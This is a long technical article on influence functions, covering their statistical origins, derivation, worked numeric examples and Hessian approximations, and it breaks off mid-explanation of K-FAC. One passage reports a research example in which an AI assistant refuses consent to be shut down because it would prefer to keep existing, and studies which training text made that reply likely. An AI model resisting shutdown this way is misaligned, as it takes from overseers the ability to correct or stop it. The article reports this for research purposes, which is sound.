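# Influence functions as an interpretability method: what they reveal about a model as a function of its training data, and where the approximation breaks

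## What influence functions are and what question they ask

An influence function is a formula from statistics that estimates how a fitted model would change if one of its data points were given slightly more weight. Statisticians developed it in the late 1960s and the 1970s to measure how much a single observation could affect a result. Since 2017, machine-learning researchers have applied it to neural networks as a method of interpretability, the study of why a trained model behaves as it does. Unlike most interpretability methods, which examine the model's internals, influence functions relate its outputs to the training data. For a given output, they estimate how far each training example pushed the model towards or away from that output.

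### Training, loss and curvature

A neural network turns an input into an output by arithmetic on a large set of adjustable numbers, its *parameters*. The *loss* measures how badly the network does on an example, and it is low when the network gives the right answer a high probability. Each setting of the parameters has an average loss over the training set, which can be pictured as the height of a point in a landscape. The *gradient* is the slope at that point, a list with one entry per parameter that records how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Training repeatedly takes small steps downhill, against the gradient. When a model has been trained to a minimum, the gradient is zero.

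*Curvature* is the rate at which the slope of the training loss changes as the parameters change. It depends on direction, just as a long valley curves sharply across its width but is nearly flat along its floor. The *Hessian* records the curvature in every direction. It is a square table of the second derivatives of the training loss, with a row and a column for every parameter. Its *eigenvalues* are the curvatures along a special set of perpendicular directions, which in the valley run across it and along it. A large positive eigenvalue means the loss curves upwards sharply in that direction, and an eigenvalue near zero means it barely curves. If an eigenvalue is negative, the loss curves downwards in that direction, so the point is not a minimum.

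Suppose one training example is given slightly more weight in the training loss. The parameters that minimize the loss shift towards values that suit that example better. The shift is small where the loss curves sharply around its minimum and large where it is nearly flat. An influence function estimates the new parameters using the gradient of the example's loss, which measures how that loss changes with the parameters, and the Hessian, which measures the curvature of the training loss.

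### Two questions about a trained model

"Why did the model produce this output?" can mean two things. One is how the model, with the parameters it has, computes this output from this input. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to answer that question by reverse-engineering networks into circuits, small groups of components that together carry out a recognisable step. A standard example is the induction head, a component of a language model. If the text has contained A followed by B, an induction head raises the probability of B when A appears again.

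It can also mean asking which training examples made the model compute that way. The parameters themselves then need explaining. The textbook chapter *Influential Instances* describes this as treating the model not as fixed "but as a function of the training data". In *Mechanistic Data Attribution*, Chen, Luo and Pan (2026) make a similar distinction, writing that research on circuits has described what models compute, while the origins of those circuits in the training data have remained elusive. Someone could know every step an induction head carries out without knowing which documents produced it, and a list of documents does not show what the network does with them.

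Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, took up the second question because existing methods had not answered it. Circuit analyses mostly covered small, simplified networks. Reading a large model's outputs also helped little, because any one output could come from anything between rote memory and creative problem solving.

In one example from Grosse and colleagues, a user told an AI assistant that the experiment was over and that it had to be shut down, but that its consent was needed first. The assistant refused, writing that it would prefer to continue existing and learning. Grosse and colleagues searched the training text of a language model with 52 billion parameters for the sequences that did most to make this reply likely. The top result was a piece of science fiction in which a crew prepares to leave behind the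 ship's computer, Hal, which one character believes to be lonely. The second was about a man stranded in a desert without water, facing a snake. Neither shares much wording with the reply, so the assistant does not appear to have copied it from either passage.

The result is evidence against verbatim copying, at least from the text the researchers searched, which was only a fraction of the model's training text. The researchers interpreted the passages as sharing a theme, the wish to go on living or operating, but the scores don't identify themes. The scores also apply to the model before fine-tuning, a further round of training that shapes its manner in conversation, whereas the fine-tuned assistant produced the response.

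### Scores, and the experiment they stand in for

The prompt and the assistant's reply together form the *query*. In general, a query is the input, or the input with its completion, for which we want to explain the model's behaviour. The mathematics also requires a *measured quantity*, a number computed from the model that represents that behaviour. Grosse and colleagues used the log-probability the model assigns to the reply given the prompt. For an image classifier, the usual choice is the loss on the image. The two choices are much the same, because the loss on a completion is its negative log-probability.

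An *influence score* is defined for one training example and one query. It is positive when giving the example more weight lowers the query's loss, and negative when it raises the loss. *Explaining Black Box Predictions and Unveiling Data Artifacts through Influence Functions* (2020) describes the same convention in terms of removal, where taking out an example with a positive score should lower the model's confidence in its prediction.

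A positive score does not mean that a training example is good. If the query is a false statement that the model made, the examples with positive scores are those that made the statement more likely. If the query is a misclassified image and the measured quantity is the loss on its *correct* label, the training examples that contributed to the error have negative scores.

The direct way to find out what a training example contributed is to delete it, train the model again, and record the change in the measured quantity. This is called *leave-one-out retraining*. *Influential Instances* does this for a small model that predicts the sex of penguins from their body measurements. The training data had 222 penguins, so the method took 222 extra rounds of training. Removing the most influential penguin changed the predicted probability by 1.2 percentage points on average.

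This is feasible with penguins, but the total training time is the number of examples multiplied by the time for one run, and both grow with the model. At one day per run, 1,000 examples would take almost three years, according to the same chapter. *Scalable Influence and Fact Tracing for Large Language Model Pretraining* deals with a model of 8 billion parameters and a corpus of more than 160 billion tokens (the word fragments in which language models read text). Cut into sequences of 512 tokens, that corpus holds over 300 million examples, and each would need its own training run. Even a few runs can take too much compute. Chen and colleagues confirmed their scores by retraining models of up to 160 million parameters, but skipped this check for models of one and seven billion because of the compute it required.

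An influence function replaces all those training runs with calculations on the one existing model. The Hessian calculation is needed only once per query, after which each training example requires one gradient. Grosse and colleagues estimate that computing these gradients for a full pretraining corpus would take as much compute as pretraining did, so they searched only part of it.

### From outliers to neural networks

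Influence functions come from robust statistics, the study of estimates that hold up when some of the data are bad. Frank Hampel introduced the idea. According to the Institute of Mathematical Statistics' *Obituary* (2018), the influence function describes the approximate effect on an estimate of inserting, deleting or modifying a single observation. For example, if the richest of ten people earned ten times more, the group's mean income would rise sharply but its median would not change. Hampel's standard account, *The Influence Curve and Its Role in Robust Estimation* (1974), made this sort of comparison precise by studying "essentially the first derivative of an estimator", the rate at which the estimate responds to a small change in the data.

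A derivative describes only small changes. For large ones, Hampel supplied the breakdown point, which is the largest share of observations that can be arbitrarily bad without making an estimator diverge.

Linear regression fits a linear formula to data. *Detection of Influential Observation in Linear Regression* (Cook, 1977) introduced a measure, now known as Cook's distance, of how far the fitted coefficients move when one observation is deleted. It multiplies how badly the observation fits by how heavily the fit depends on it. For least squares, a statistician can calculate the exact effect of every deletion from a single fit.

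Cook tried his distance measure on employment figures for 1947 to 1962. The year that fitted worst, 1956, had a distance of only 0.23. The largest distance was 0.61, for 1951, the first full year of the Korean War, which fitted less badly. A search for outliers would therefore have picked 1956 instead of the most influential year. Cook did not regard his diagnostics as an application of Hampel's theory, and he suspected that the influence curve might be "more of a hindrance than a help" in this setting (Cook, 1986).

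Neither line of work had much effect on machine learning until Koh and Liang (2017), in *Understanding Black-box Predictions via Influence Functions*, carried the method over to neural networks. They named two obstacles. Second derivatives are expensive, and the theory assumes a loss that is smooth and strictly convex, a single bowl with one lowest point. (Their basic formula also has the opposite sign to the convention above, so that a positive value marks a harmful example.)

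They first tested the method where its assumptions hold, on a logistic regression, a simple linear classifier, trained on 55,000 images of handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset. They picked a test image that the model got wrong, then deleted each of the 500 training images with the largest scores in turn and retrained. The predicted changes in loss closely matched the actual ones. A smaller task, telling 1s from 7s, showed what the Hessian contributes. When it is left out, every training 7 appears to help the model recognise a test 7, but including it reveals that many of them do harm, because the model treats them as very different from the test image.

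In one practical test, Koh and Liang trained a model to predict whether diabetic patients would be readmitted to hospital. They first removed young children from the training data until only four remained, three of whom had been readmitted. The model then misjudged many children in the test set. Inspecting its coefficients did not reveal the cause, since 14 of the 127 features had a larger coefficient than the one for being a child. Koh and Liang then calculated influence scores for one misjudged child. The four children in the training data were 30 to 40 times as influential as the next patients on the list, with the three readmitted children pushing the model towards the error and the fourth pushing against it. In another test, they flipped a tenth of the labels in a set of emails marked as spam or not spam. Checking emails in order of their influence on their own loss repaired the data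 faster than checking those with the highest loss.

Koh and Liang compared two classifiers trained to separate dogs from fish: a support vector machine that relies on the similarity of raw pixels, and Inception v3, a large image network. Both correctly classified the same picture of a fish. For the support vector machine, the most influential training pictures were those closest to it in pixels, with nearby fish helping the prediction and nearby dogs hurting it. For Inception, distance in pixels mattered much less, and some of the most helpful training pictures were dogs. Two models can therefore give the same answer because of different training examples. In another experiment on Inception, Koh and Liang targeted each correctly classified test image separately. For 57% of these images, they could flip the prediction by altering a single training picture too slightly for the eye to notice.

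These results are limited evidence about deep networks because Koh and Liang froze all of Inception except its top layer. As they point out, training that layer alone is equivalent to logistic regression on fixed features, so the loss was still convex.

They also tested the method outside its assumptions. The loss of a linear support vector machine has a kink where no second derivative exists, and the plain calculation badly overestimated the effects of deleting training examples from this model. When they replaced the kink with a smooth bend, for the calculation only, the predicted effects correlated with the results of retraining at 0.95. A convolutional network, the usual architecture for images, was a harder case because they stopped training before it reached a minimum. The theory requires a positive definite Hessian, which this network did not have, so they added a small constant to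 the curvature in every direction. The correlation was 0.86 over the 100 most influential training images.

That last number did much to make the method look usable on neural networks, but it came from a network with only 2,616 parameters, trained on a tenth of MNIST. After each deletion, Koh and Liang resumed training from the existing parameters instead of starting from scratch, which favours a method that assumes the parameters change little. In 2023, Grosse and colleagues listed poor agreement with actual retraining as a known limitation of influence functions for neural networks.

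## Treating a model as a function of its training data

If the architecture and training procedure stay fixed, changing the training data changes the model's parameters. Influence functions make this dependence precise by giving every training example a weight, normally 1, that multiplies its loss. Training then maps a list of weights to a set of parameters, and an example's influence is the rate at which the parameters change as its weight changes.

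The weights are needed because a derivative requires something that varies smoothly, and an example is either in the dataset or not. Deleting an example means changing its weight from 1 to 0, and adding a second copy means changing it from 1 to 2. Koh and Liang handle edits by moving weight from the original example to the edited one. The method can therefore cover a corrected label or a reworded sentence, even though one word can't change smoothly into another.

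### Deriving the formula

Write L(z, θ) for the loss on example z when the parameters are θ. Training on n examples minimizes their average loss, J(θ). Now choose one example z and add a small extra weight ε to its loss. The *response function* gives the parameters that training would then produce:

θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes J(θ) + ε L(z, θ)

At ε = 0 this is the trained model, with parameters θ₀. Each example has weight 1/n in the average, so ε = −1/n deletes z and ε = 1/n adds a second copy.

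The gradient is zero at a minimum, so for every ε

∇J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

For most models nobody can solve this equation for θ(ε), but the implicit function theorem lets us find the slope of θ(ε) at zero without solving it. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) sets out the theorem in full. Suppose F(x, y) = 0 at some point, and the matrix of derivatives of F with respect to y is invertible there. Then, close to that point, exactly one smooth function y = g(x) passes through it and satisfies the equation. Here x is the extra weight ε, y is the parameters θ, and F is the gradient above. The derivative of a gradient is a Hessian, so the theorem requires the Hessian of the training loss at θ₀, written H, to be invertible.

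Since the equation holds for every small ε, its left side stays at zero as ε changes, and so the derivative of the left side is zero too:

[∇²J(θ(ε)) + ε ∇²L(z, θ(ε))] dθ/dε + ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0

At ε = 0 the second term in the brackets disappears and the first becomes H. Rearranging gives the influence of z on the parameters:

dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

The gradient ∇L(z, θ₀) measures the pull of the training example z on the parameters, and multiplying by H⁻¹ converts that pull into how far the parameters move. Koh and Liang describe H⁻¹ as measuring the "resistance" of the other training examples.

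A list of billions of parameter changes is of little use to a reader, so the last step is to ask what the shift does to a measured quantity f. By the chain rule, its rate of change is the gradient of f multiplied by the rate of change of the parameters:

df/dε = −∇f(θ₀) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

If f is the loss on a query q, reversing the sign gives the influence score, which is positive when more weight on z lowers the query's loss:

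score(z, q) = ∇L(q, θ₀) · H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ₀)

Deleting z should then raise the query's loss by about score/n. The estimate for a group of examples is the sum of their individual estimates.

### What the derivation takes for granted

Four premises connect this formula to the effect of changing the data and training again:

1. Training ends at one definite minimum, so that each list of weights gives one set of parameters.
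2. The Hessian at that minimum is invertible.
3. A first-order step, which follows the slope in a straight line, is accurate for the change in question.
4. The effect of an example does not depend on when it came up during training.

Logistic regression with a penalty on large parameters has a single minimum. More generally, a convex loss with such a penalty has a unique minimizer for any dataset, as Sun and Valaee (2026) note in *A Dual Representation of Influence Functions for Linearizable Models*. Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, require a unique minimizer in their definition of the response function. Neural networks usually have many minima, and the random starting point can affect which one training approaches. Training often stops before it reaches any of them.

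The calculus does not require a unique minimum. Geertsema and Geertsema (2026), in *Influence Is the Target-Response Jacobian Times Residuals*, assume only a point with zero gradient and an invertible Hessian. However, the theorem guarantees a unique minimizer only near the trained parameters, and only for example weights close to 1 (*Bayesian Influence Functions for Hessian-Free Data Attribution*, 2025). The formula therefore tracks the minimum the model is already in. If training from scratch reaches a different one, the slope can be correct and still fail to predict the retrained model.

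In a large network some curvatures are zero or close to it, so H may have no usable inverse, and practitioners add damping to get one. The formula also contains only gradients and curvature at the final parameters, so it gives an example the same score whether training used it in the first hour or the last.

The slope can be defined without relying on a minimum. *Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (2026) treats the model's output as a function of all the example weights, through every step of the training run, and takes the derivative where all the weights are 1. *MAGIC* (2025), a method by Ilyas and Engstrom, uses this derivative to predict the effect of removing any subset of the data. It avoids the Hessian and does not assume that training has converged, but it still extrapolates linearly from one point, so it depends on the same premise about first-order steps.

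### An example with four numbers

We can check that premise by hand with a model that has a single parameter θ, which it predicts for everything. Its loss on a data point y is ½(θ − y)², and its training data are 1, 2, 3 and 10. The average loss is lowest at the mean, so θ = 4. The average loss has only one minimum, its Hessian is 1, and the order of the data makes no difference, so only the first-order step can introduce error.

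For the data point 10, the gradient of the loss is θ − y = −6. The formula gives dθ/dε = −(1)⁻¹ × (−6) = 6, so extra weight on the 10 raises the estimate. Deleting the point corresponds to ε = −1/4, so the predicted change is −6/4 = −1.5, which would take θ from 4 to 2.5. But the mean of 1, 2 and 3 is 2, so the true change is −2.

The response function is simple enough here to write out in full:

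θ(ε) = (4 + 10ε) / (1 + ε)

This is a curve, and the formula replaces it with its tangent at ε = 0. The curve bends because adding or removing weight changes the curvature of the training loss. Each of the four points contributes a quarter of the curvature, so deleting the 10 reduces it from 1 to 3/4. Dividing the pull of −6/4 by 3/4 gives the correct change of −2, but the formula divides by the old curvature of 1. The change in curvature is the term ε ∇²L, which dropped out of the derivation at ε = 0.

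Geertsema and Geertsema explain the error another way. To first order, deleting a training point has the same effect as changing its target value to the model's current prediction. If the 10 becomes a 4, the data are 1, 2, 3 and 4, whose mean is 2.5, as the formula predicted. The changed point no longer pulls the estimate above 4, but it still counts towards the mean and keeps it closer to 4. Actually deleting the point lowers the mean to 2.

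Suppose the dataset contains 100 copies of each number. The mean is still 4, but each 10 supplies 1/400 of the curvature. The formula predicts that removing one 10 will change the mean by −6/400 = −0.01500, and retraining gives −6/399 = −0.01504. The error is now 0.25% of the true change, down from 25%.

| Change to the data | Formula | Retraining |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the 10 from 1, 2, 3, 10 | −1.5 | −2 |
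| Add a second 10 to 1, 2, 3, 10 | +1.5 | +1.2 |
| Remove one 10 of 100, with 100 copies of each number | −0.01500 | −0.01504 |
| Remove all 100 of the 10s | −1.5 | −2 |

More data alone does not make the formula accurate. Removing all 100 of the 10s produces as large an error as removing the single 10 from four data points, because both remove a quarter of the curvature. According to Sun and Valaee, the Hessian of the full data can stand in for the Hessian after removal when the share of data removed is small. The table also shows that adding and removing an example have equal and opposite effects only to first order. Adding a second 10 moves the mean by 1.2, whereas deleting the original moves it by 2.

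### When the error changes the ranking

Statisticians have known the exact correction for least squares since the 1970s. Deleting a data point changes the fit by the influence estimate divided by 1 − h, where h is the point's *leverage*, a measure of how strongly the fit at that point depends on the point's own value. In the four-number example, every point has a leverage of 1/4, so the estimate of −1.5 becomes −1.5 / (3/4) = −2.

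Since all four leverages are equal, the formula underestimates every deletion by the same proportion and still ranks them correctly. Hu, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Most Influential Subset Selection*, show that this ranking can fail in linear regression when leverages differ. In one dataset they constructed, removing the point with the highest leverage changed the prediction most, but a different point had the highest influence score because the formula underestimated the high-leverage point's effect more severely. A high correlation between estimated and true effects does not rule this out, because the errors are largest for the extreme points that users of influence functions usually look for.

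The same thing happens outside least squares. Rubinstein and Hopkins (*Rescaled Influence Functions*, 2025) trained logistic regressions on image, text and audio datasets, removed between 0.1% and 5% of the training examples, and retrained. Influence functions typically underestimated the effects of removal. A *Newton step*, which uses the curvature of the remaining data instead of the full data, was much more accurate. Their own method, which divides each example's influence by 1 minus its leverage, was also much more accurate and needs less computation than a Newton step.

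The ordinary formula was accurate when there were many more examples than parameters, or when strong regularization (a penalty on large parameters) supplied most of the curvature. Deleting data leaves the penalty in place, so the curvature hardly changes. On a dataset of 1,800 dog and fish images with 2,048 features each, the formula was accurate only under strong regularization. All these models have convex losses, so the shortfall cannot come from multiple minima or unfinished training.

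### What kind of knowledge the slope gives

An influence score estimates how a model's behaviour would change if one training example's weight changed slightly. *Understanding Influence Functions and Datamodels via Harmonic Analysis* (Saunshi, Gupta and colleagues, 2022) calls this continuous influence and distinguishes it from discrete influence, the effect of adding or removing an example entirely. For discrete influence, a model's behaviour is a function of which examples are in the training set. There are 2ⁿ possible subsets of n examples, and the influence-function formula uses the model trained on only one of them, the full training set.

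Measuring influence on a chosen quantity, such as the loss on a query, adds a further approximation. Suppose the query is a new data point with the value 3. The model predicts 4, so the query's loss is ½ and its gradient is 1. The influence scores of 1, 2, 3 and 10 are then 3, 2, 1 and −6. The 10 is harmful, and the formula predicts that deleting it would change the query's loss by −6/4 = −1.5. That would make the loss −1, but a squared error cannot be negative. The loss actually stays at ½, because the estimate moves from 4 to 2 and both are one unit from 3. The score does correctly indicate that slightly reducing the weight on the 10 would lower the loss.

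*Assessing Per-Sample Membership Inference Vulnerability without Retraining* (2026) separates the two errors for least squares, using the deleted example's own loss. The same calculation for the four numbers shows that deleting the 10 raises the loss on it from 18 to 32, an increase of 14, while the influence formula predicts an increase of 9. Using the curvature of the remaining data brings the prediction to 12. The last 2 are missing because the formula treats the query's loss as a straight line when it is curved. Correcting the parameters is therefore not always enough to correct the score.

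The four scores for the query 3 add up to zero. This is true for any query when training has reached a minimum of the plain average loss, because the training gradients sum to zero there. Multiplying every example's weight in the loss by the same factor does not move that minimum. The scores therefore describe a balance between examples that push the model in different directions, and do not measure how much of a prediction each example supplied.

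The content of an example can matter even when its influence score is zero. Geertsema and Geertsema compare the slope with respect to an example's weight to the slope with respect to its target, the value the model is meant to predict for it. For common losses such as squared error, the weight slope equals the target slope multiplied by the *residual*, the gap between target and prediction. If a fifth data point had the value 4, its residual would be zero and so would its influence, since deleting it would leave the mean unchanged. Yet changing its value would move the mean as much as changing any other. In a model that fits its training data closely, many examples have near-zero influence for this reason.

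Geertsema and Geertsema tested the difference on a model of Californian house prices by estimating how its predictions would shift if the values at the dataset's upper cap had been recorded higher. For increases of 5% to 50%, they compared the estimated shifts with the actual shifts after refitting, using R², which is 1 for perfect agreement. The target slope scored between 0.98 and 1.00, while influence scored at most 0.27. They do not consider this a failure of influence functions, which correctly measured sensitivity to the weights on training examples. The target slope is the derivative to use for estimating the effect of a different label.

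### Is this interpretability?

The case for calling influence functions an interpretability method is that people can read training data but not parameters. In the one-parameter model, θ is 4, but it would also be 4 if all four data points were 4, so inspecting the parameter cannot distinguish the two datasets. The influences of the individual points on θ can, since they are −3, −2, −1 and 6 in the original dataset and all zero in the other. They show that only the original estimate depends on a single high value, which matters to anyone deciding whether to trust it. Similarly, inspecting the coefficients of Koh and Liang's more realistic hospital model did not reveal the source of its errors.

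For a language model, the training examples are passages of text that a person can compare with the output. Grosse and colleagues argue that seeing the influential passages can help distinguish between competing explanations of almost any high-level behaviour. For example, a correct solution to a problem is more likely to be memorized if it depends mostly on copies of that problem, and more likely to reflect some form of generalization if it depends on different problems that use the same method.

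A serious objection is that many of the questions people ask concern large changes to the data, and a slope at one point gives little information about those. Someone who wonders whether an assistant resists shutdown because of science fiction probably wants to know how it would behave if trained on no such stories, and removing a whole genre is a large change. Koh and Liang acknowledged the problem, leaving open how to estimate the effect of a whole subpopulation of patients.

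Adding up the scores gives a partial answer. In the dataset with 100 copies of each number, each 10 appears negligible on its own, but their scores sum to −1.5, which has the right sign and is three quarters of the right size. Hu and colleagues show that sums can also be badly wrong. When a group consists of copies of one example, its combined effect exceeds the sum of the individual effects, by a ratio that has no upper limit. Effects can also cancel, so that removing the two examples with the largest individual effects changes the prediction less than removing one of them. This happened even when the individual effects were exact.

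The strength of the objection depends on how close to linear the map is, which varies from case to case. Saunshi and colleagues trained networks on random subsets of a dataset and asked whether a linear function of which examples were present could predict the output on a test example. A linear function tends to fit well when heavily overlapping training sets lead to similar outputs. They measured this stability on a scale with a maximum of 1, and about 44% of 1,000 test examples scored above 0.9. The linear fit was better where the model was confidently right or wrong, and stability was low near the boundary between two answers. They also describe simple settings in which adding up the effects of individual examples misestimates the effect of the group by a factor that grows exponentially with the group's size.

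Their result gives some support to scoring examples one at a time, but less to the influence formula in particular. The best linear function over many random subsets summarizes the results of many training runs, whereas the formula calculates its slope from one trained model, so the two linear approximations may differ.

Grosse and colleagues expect influence functions to miss some large changes, including the formation of complex circuits and wholesale reorganizations of a model's representations. Suppose a group of documents led a network to develop an induction head early in training. By the end of training, other text may be enough to maintain the circuit. Slightly lowering the weight on the original documents might then change almost nothing, even if a network trained without them would never have formed the circuit.

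## Inverting the Hessian: flat directions, damping and approximations

An influence score combines the gradients of two losses with the inverse of the Hessian. Training already requires gradients at every step, but the inverse is much harder to compute. The Hessian of a model with a billion parameters has 10¹⁸ entries, far too many to store. Even if a computer could store them, the inverse might not exist, or small errors might dominate it. Researchers therefore approximate the inverse, and their choice of approximation affects which training examples rank as most influential.

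### Dividing by curvature

Call the Hessian's perpendicular directions, its *eigenvectors*, v₁, v₂ and so on, and their curvatures κ₁, κ₂ and so on. The influence score is then a sum with one term per direction:

score(z, q) = Σₖ (∇L(q)·vₖ)(∇L(z)·vₖ) / κₖ

Each term is the query's gradient along one direction times the training example's gradient along it, divided by the curvature in that direction. For the same gradients, a direction with a curvature of 0.001 counts a thousand times as much as one with a curvature of 1. In principle this is correct, because a small push moves the parameters a long way in a flat direction. But the division magnifies any error in the gradients just as much, which can add false linear trends to influence scores. If the curvature is exactly zero, the term is undefined.

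Negative curvature along a direction reverses the sign of that direction's term in the influence estimate. A training example that moves the model towards the query along that direction then counts as moving it away.

Trained networks have both near-zero and negative eigenvalues. *Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (Schioppa, Filippova and colleagues, 2023) points out that most of a network's eigenvalues tend to cluster near zero. In its experiments on a ResNet, a common type of image network, the smallest eigenvalue was about −5, while the regularization added only about 0.0001, which changes −5 by almost nothing. Adding 4.99 would be worse, because it would leave an eigenvalue of −0.01, and dividing by that would magnify the term a hundredfold. Only a constant above 5 would make every eigenvalue positive, but it would be far larger than the eigenvalues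 near zero and would hide the differences between them.

### What damping does to the answer

The one-parameter model from the previous section predicts 4, the mean of its training data 1, 2, 3 and 10. We can give it a flat direction by writing its parameter as θ = a + b, which adds a second parameter without changing the predictions. The Hessian becomes a two-by-two matrix with 1 in every entry. Its eigenvalue is 2 along the direction in which a and b rise together by equal amounts, and 0 along the direction in which one rises as the other falls by the same amount. Training therefore fixes the sum at 4 but not the individual values, so a = 1 and b = 3 fit the data as well as a = 2 and b = 2.

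The influence of the 10 on the prediction still has a definite value, because the gradient of its loss, (−6, −6), lies entirely along the curved direction. Dividing by 2 and reversing the sign gives a shift of 3 in each parameter, so the sum shifts by 6, as in the one-parameter model.

This Hessian has no ordinary inverse because one eigenvalue is zero. Damping adds a positive constant λ to both eigenvalues, making them 2 + λ and λ. The inverse then exists, but the effect on the prediction becomes 12/(2 + λ).

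Rounding error is one reason to accept that change. Suppose rounding turns the gradient for the 10 into (−6.001, −5.999) and the gradient of the prediction from (1, 1) into (1.001, 0.999). Each gradient now has a small component along the flat direction, and the formula divides the product of these two components by λ.

| Damping | Effect of the 10, exact gradients | Effect of the 10, rounded gradients |
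|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 (ignoring the flat direction) | no value |
| 0.000001 | 6.00 | 8.00 |
| 0.1 | 5.71 | 5.71 |
| 2 | 3.00 | 3.00 |

With very light damping, errors of a thousandth change the answer by a third. Damping of 0.1 removes that error but biases the answer by 5%, and damping of 2 halves it.

In general, damping multiplies each direction's term by κ/(κ + λ). Terms with curvature well above λ hardly change, while those with curvature well below it almost disappear. Damping can therefore change the ranking of training examples as well as the size of their scores. Suppose one example overlaps with the query only along a direction of curvature 2, with a gradient product of 6, and another overlaps only along a direction of curvature 0.1, with a gradient product of 0.5. Their undamped scores are 3 and 5. With λ = 0.1, the scores become 2.86 and 2.5, so the first example ranks higher.

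Damping is equivalent to adding a penalty to the training loss that grows with the squared distance from the trained parameters. A damped score therefore estimates how the model would respond to a change in the data if this penalty also kept its parameters near their trained values. The formula doesn't determine how strong the penalty should be, so two researchers can apply influence functions to the same model and data, choose different damping, and rank different training examples as most influential.

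### The Gauss-Newton matrix

Damping deals with curvatures near zero but not with large negative ones. The usual remedy for those is to replace the Hessian with the Gauss-Newton matrix. Hong, Mlodozeniec and colleagues (2025), in *Better Hessians Matter*, write the Hessian as a sum of two parts, H = G + R:

G = average over examples of JᵀCJ

R = average over examples of Σₖ gₖ ∇²uₖ

Here u₁, u₂ and so on are the network's outputs for an example, and J records how each output changes with each parameter. C is the curvature of the loss as a function of the outputs, and gₖ is the slope of the loss with respect to output k. G is the Gauss-Newton matrix, which is what the Hessian would be if the outputs were linear in the parameters. For squared error and the usual log-probability loss, C has no negative eigenvalues, so G has none either, and any negative curvature in the Hessian comes from R.

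Suppose the model in the example instead predicts a × b, and training stops early at a = b = 1, where the prediction is 1. The Hessian's eigenvalues are then 3 and −1, with the negative one along the direction in which a and b increase together. The influence formula gives −18 for the effect of the 10 on the prediction, which would mean that giving the largest number more weight lowers the prediction. With the Gauss-Newton matrix, whose eigenvalues are 2 and 0, the formula gives +9. If training continues to a = b = 2, where the model predicts 4, R is zero and both matrices give 6.

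R is small when the model fits every training example closely, because the slopes gₖ are then near zero. It is also small in very wide networks whose outputs stay almost linear in the parameters during training. Otherwise, discarding R omits curvature that matters. The Gauss-Newton matrix also still has flat directions, so it still needs damping. Bae and colleagues showed that influence functions calculated with the damped matrix approximate the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF) rather than the effect of retraining. The PBRF keeps the model close to its trained parameters and outputs.

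### Iterative solvers

The formula never needs the whole inverse, only its product with a gradient g. That product is the vector u that solves

(H + λI) u = g

where I is the identity matrix. An iterative solver starts with a guess for u and improves it step by step. Each step requires multiplying the curvature matrix by a vector, which a computer can do without writing the matrix out. Klochkov and Liu (2024), in *Revisiting Inverse Hessian Vector Products for Calculating Influence Functions*, do this for the Gauss-Newton matrix by running the network forwards three times and backwards once.

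The traditional solver is the *conjugate gradient* method, which assumes that every eigenvalue is positive. When Schioppa and colleagues used it on the full Hessian, the resulting scores had a correlation near zero with the changes in loss they measured when they continued training with a reweighted example. They traced the failure to negative eigenvalues and switched to the *conjugate residual* method, which allows them. Without that diagnosis, they could easily have blamed influence functions for a fault in the solver.

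Koh and Liang used a different solver, LiSSA (Linear time Stochastic Second-order Algorithm), which estimates the curvature from a random batch of training examples at each step. Its update is

u ← u − η[(H̃ + λI) u − g]

where H̃ is the batch's estimate and η is the step size. If H̃ were exact, each step would multiply the remaining error along a direction of curvature κ by 1 − η(κ + λ). In the a + b model with damping of 0.1, a step size of 0.4 gives factors of 0.16 along the curved direction and 0.96 along the flat one. The error along the flat direction takes about 56 steps to shrink tenfold. A step size of 1 gives a factor of −1.1 along the curved direction, so the error there grows with every step. If κ + λ is negative, the factor is above 1 for any step size, and LiSSA can't converge.

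The largest curvature therefore limits the step size, and the damping determines how many steps LiSSA needs. Klochkov and Liu estimated the largest eigenvalue of the Gauss-Newton matrix for several models instead of finding a step size by trial and error. It was about 270 for ResNet-18 (11 million parameters) and about 5,600 for the language model Mistral (7 billion). With damping of 5, they recommend at least 150 steps for ResNet-18 and 2,000 for Mistral. In their rule, the number of steps is inversely proportional to the damping, so lowering the damping to reduce bias takes more computing time. With damping of 0.05, Mistral would require some 200,000 steps.

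Small batches can also stop LiSSA from converging, even with a suitable step size, because the curvature of one batch may be much sharper than the average. Koh and Liang's version allowed batches of a single example. Klochkov and Liu derived a minimum batch size from the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the largest one. The minimum was only about 100 images for ResNet-18 and about 200 tokens for Mistral, and many single documents contain more than 200 tokens.

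### Working in fewer dimensions

*Arnoldi projection* removes the flat directions instead of damping them. It estimates the eigenvectors whose eigenvalues are largest in absolute value and allows the parameters to move only along those. In the a + b model, this would keep the direction in which both parameters rise, fix the difference between them, and give exactly 6. Schioppa and colleagues kept 32 directions in their experiments on correcting errors. Finding the directions took up to two hours, and scoring the data then took a few minutes.

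Projection discards the low-curvature directions, which the exact formula weights most heavily. This is harmless if those directions contain only noise, but it loses information if some of them reflect what the model learned from a few unusual examples. Projection also keeps large negative eigenvalues, because it selects eigenvalues by absolute value.

Sun and Valaee make the problem smaller without discarding directions. Their *dual representation* requires solving a system whose size depends on the number of training examples and model outputs instead of the number of parameters. It suits large models trained on small datasets, provided they behave almost linearly in their parameters throughout training.

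### EK-FAC, step by step

For large language models, a solver that needs thousands of steps per query takes a great deal of compute. EK-FAC (Eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-Factored Approximate Curvature) instead builds a simplified curvature matrix that takes little compute to invert, and reuses it for every query. It starts with the Gauss-Newton matrix, makes two further simplifications, and then partly corrects the second.

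The first approximation is to treat each layer separately. The full matrix has entries for how changes in one layer's parameters interact with changes in another's. EK-FAC sets those entries to zero, which leaves one block per layer, and each block can be inverted on its own.

A single block is still too large. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its block has 10¹² entries. The second simplification uses the fact that the gradient for the weight from input i to output j is aᵢsⱼ, where aᵢ is the activation coming in and sⱼ is the gradient of the loss at that output. Each entry of the block is the average over the data of a product of two activations and two output gradients. K-FAC, the older method that EK-FAC builds on, assumes that activations and output gradients are independent. It stores the average products of activations in one table and the average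 products of output gradients in another, then multiplies an entry from each to approximate an entry of the block. Each table here has only a million entries, and inverting the two tables is enough to invert the approximate block.

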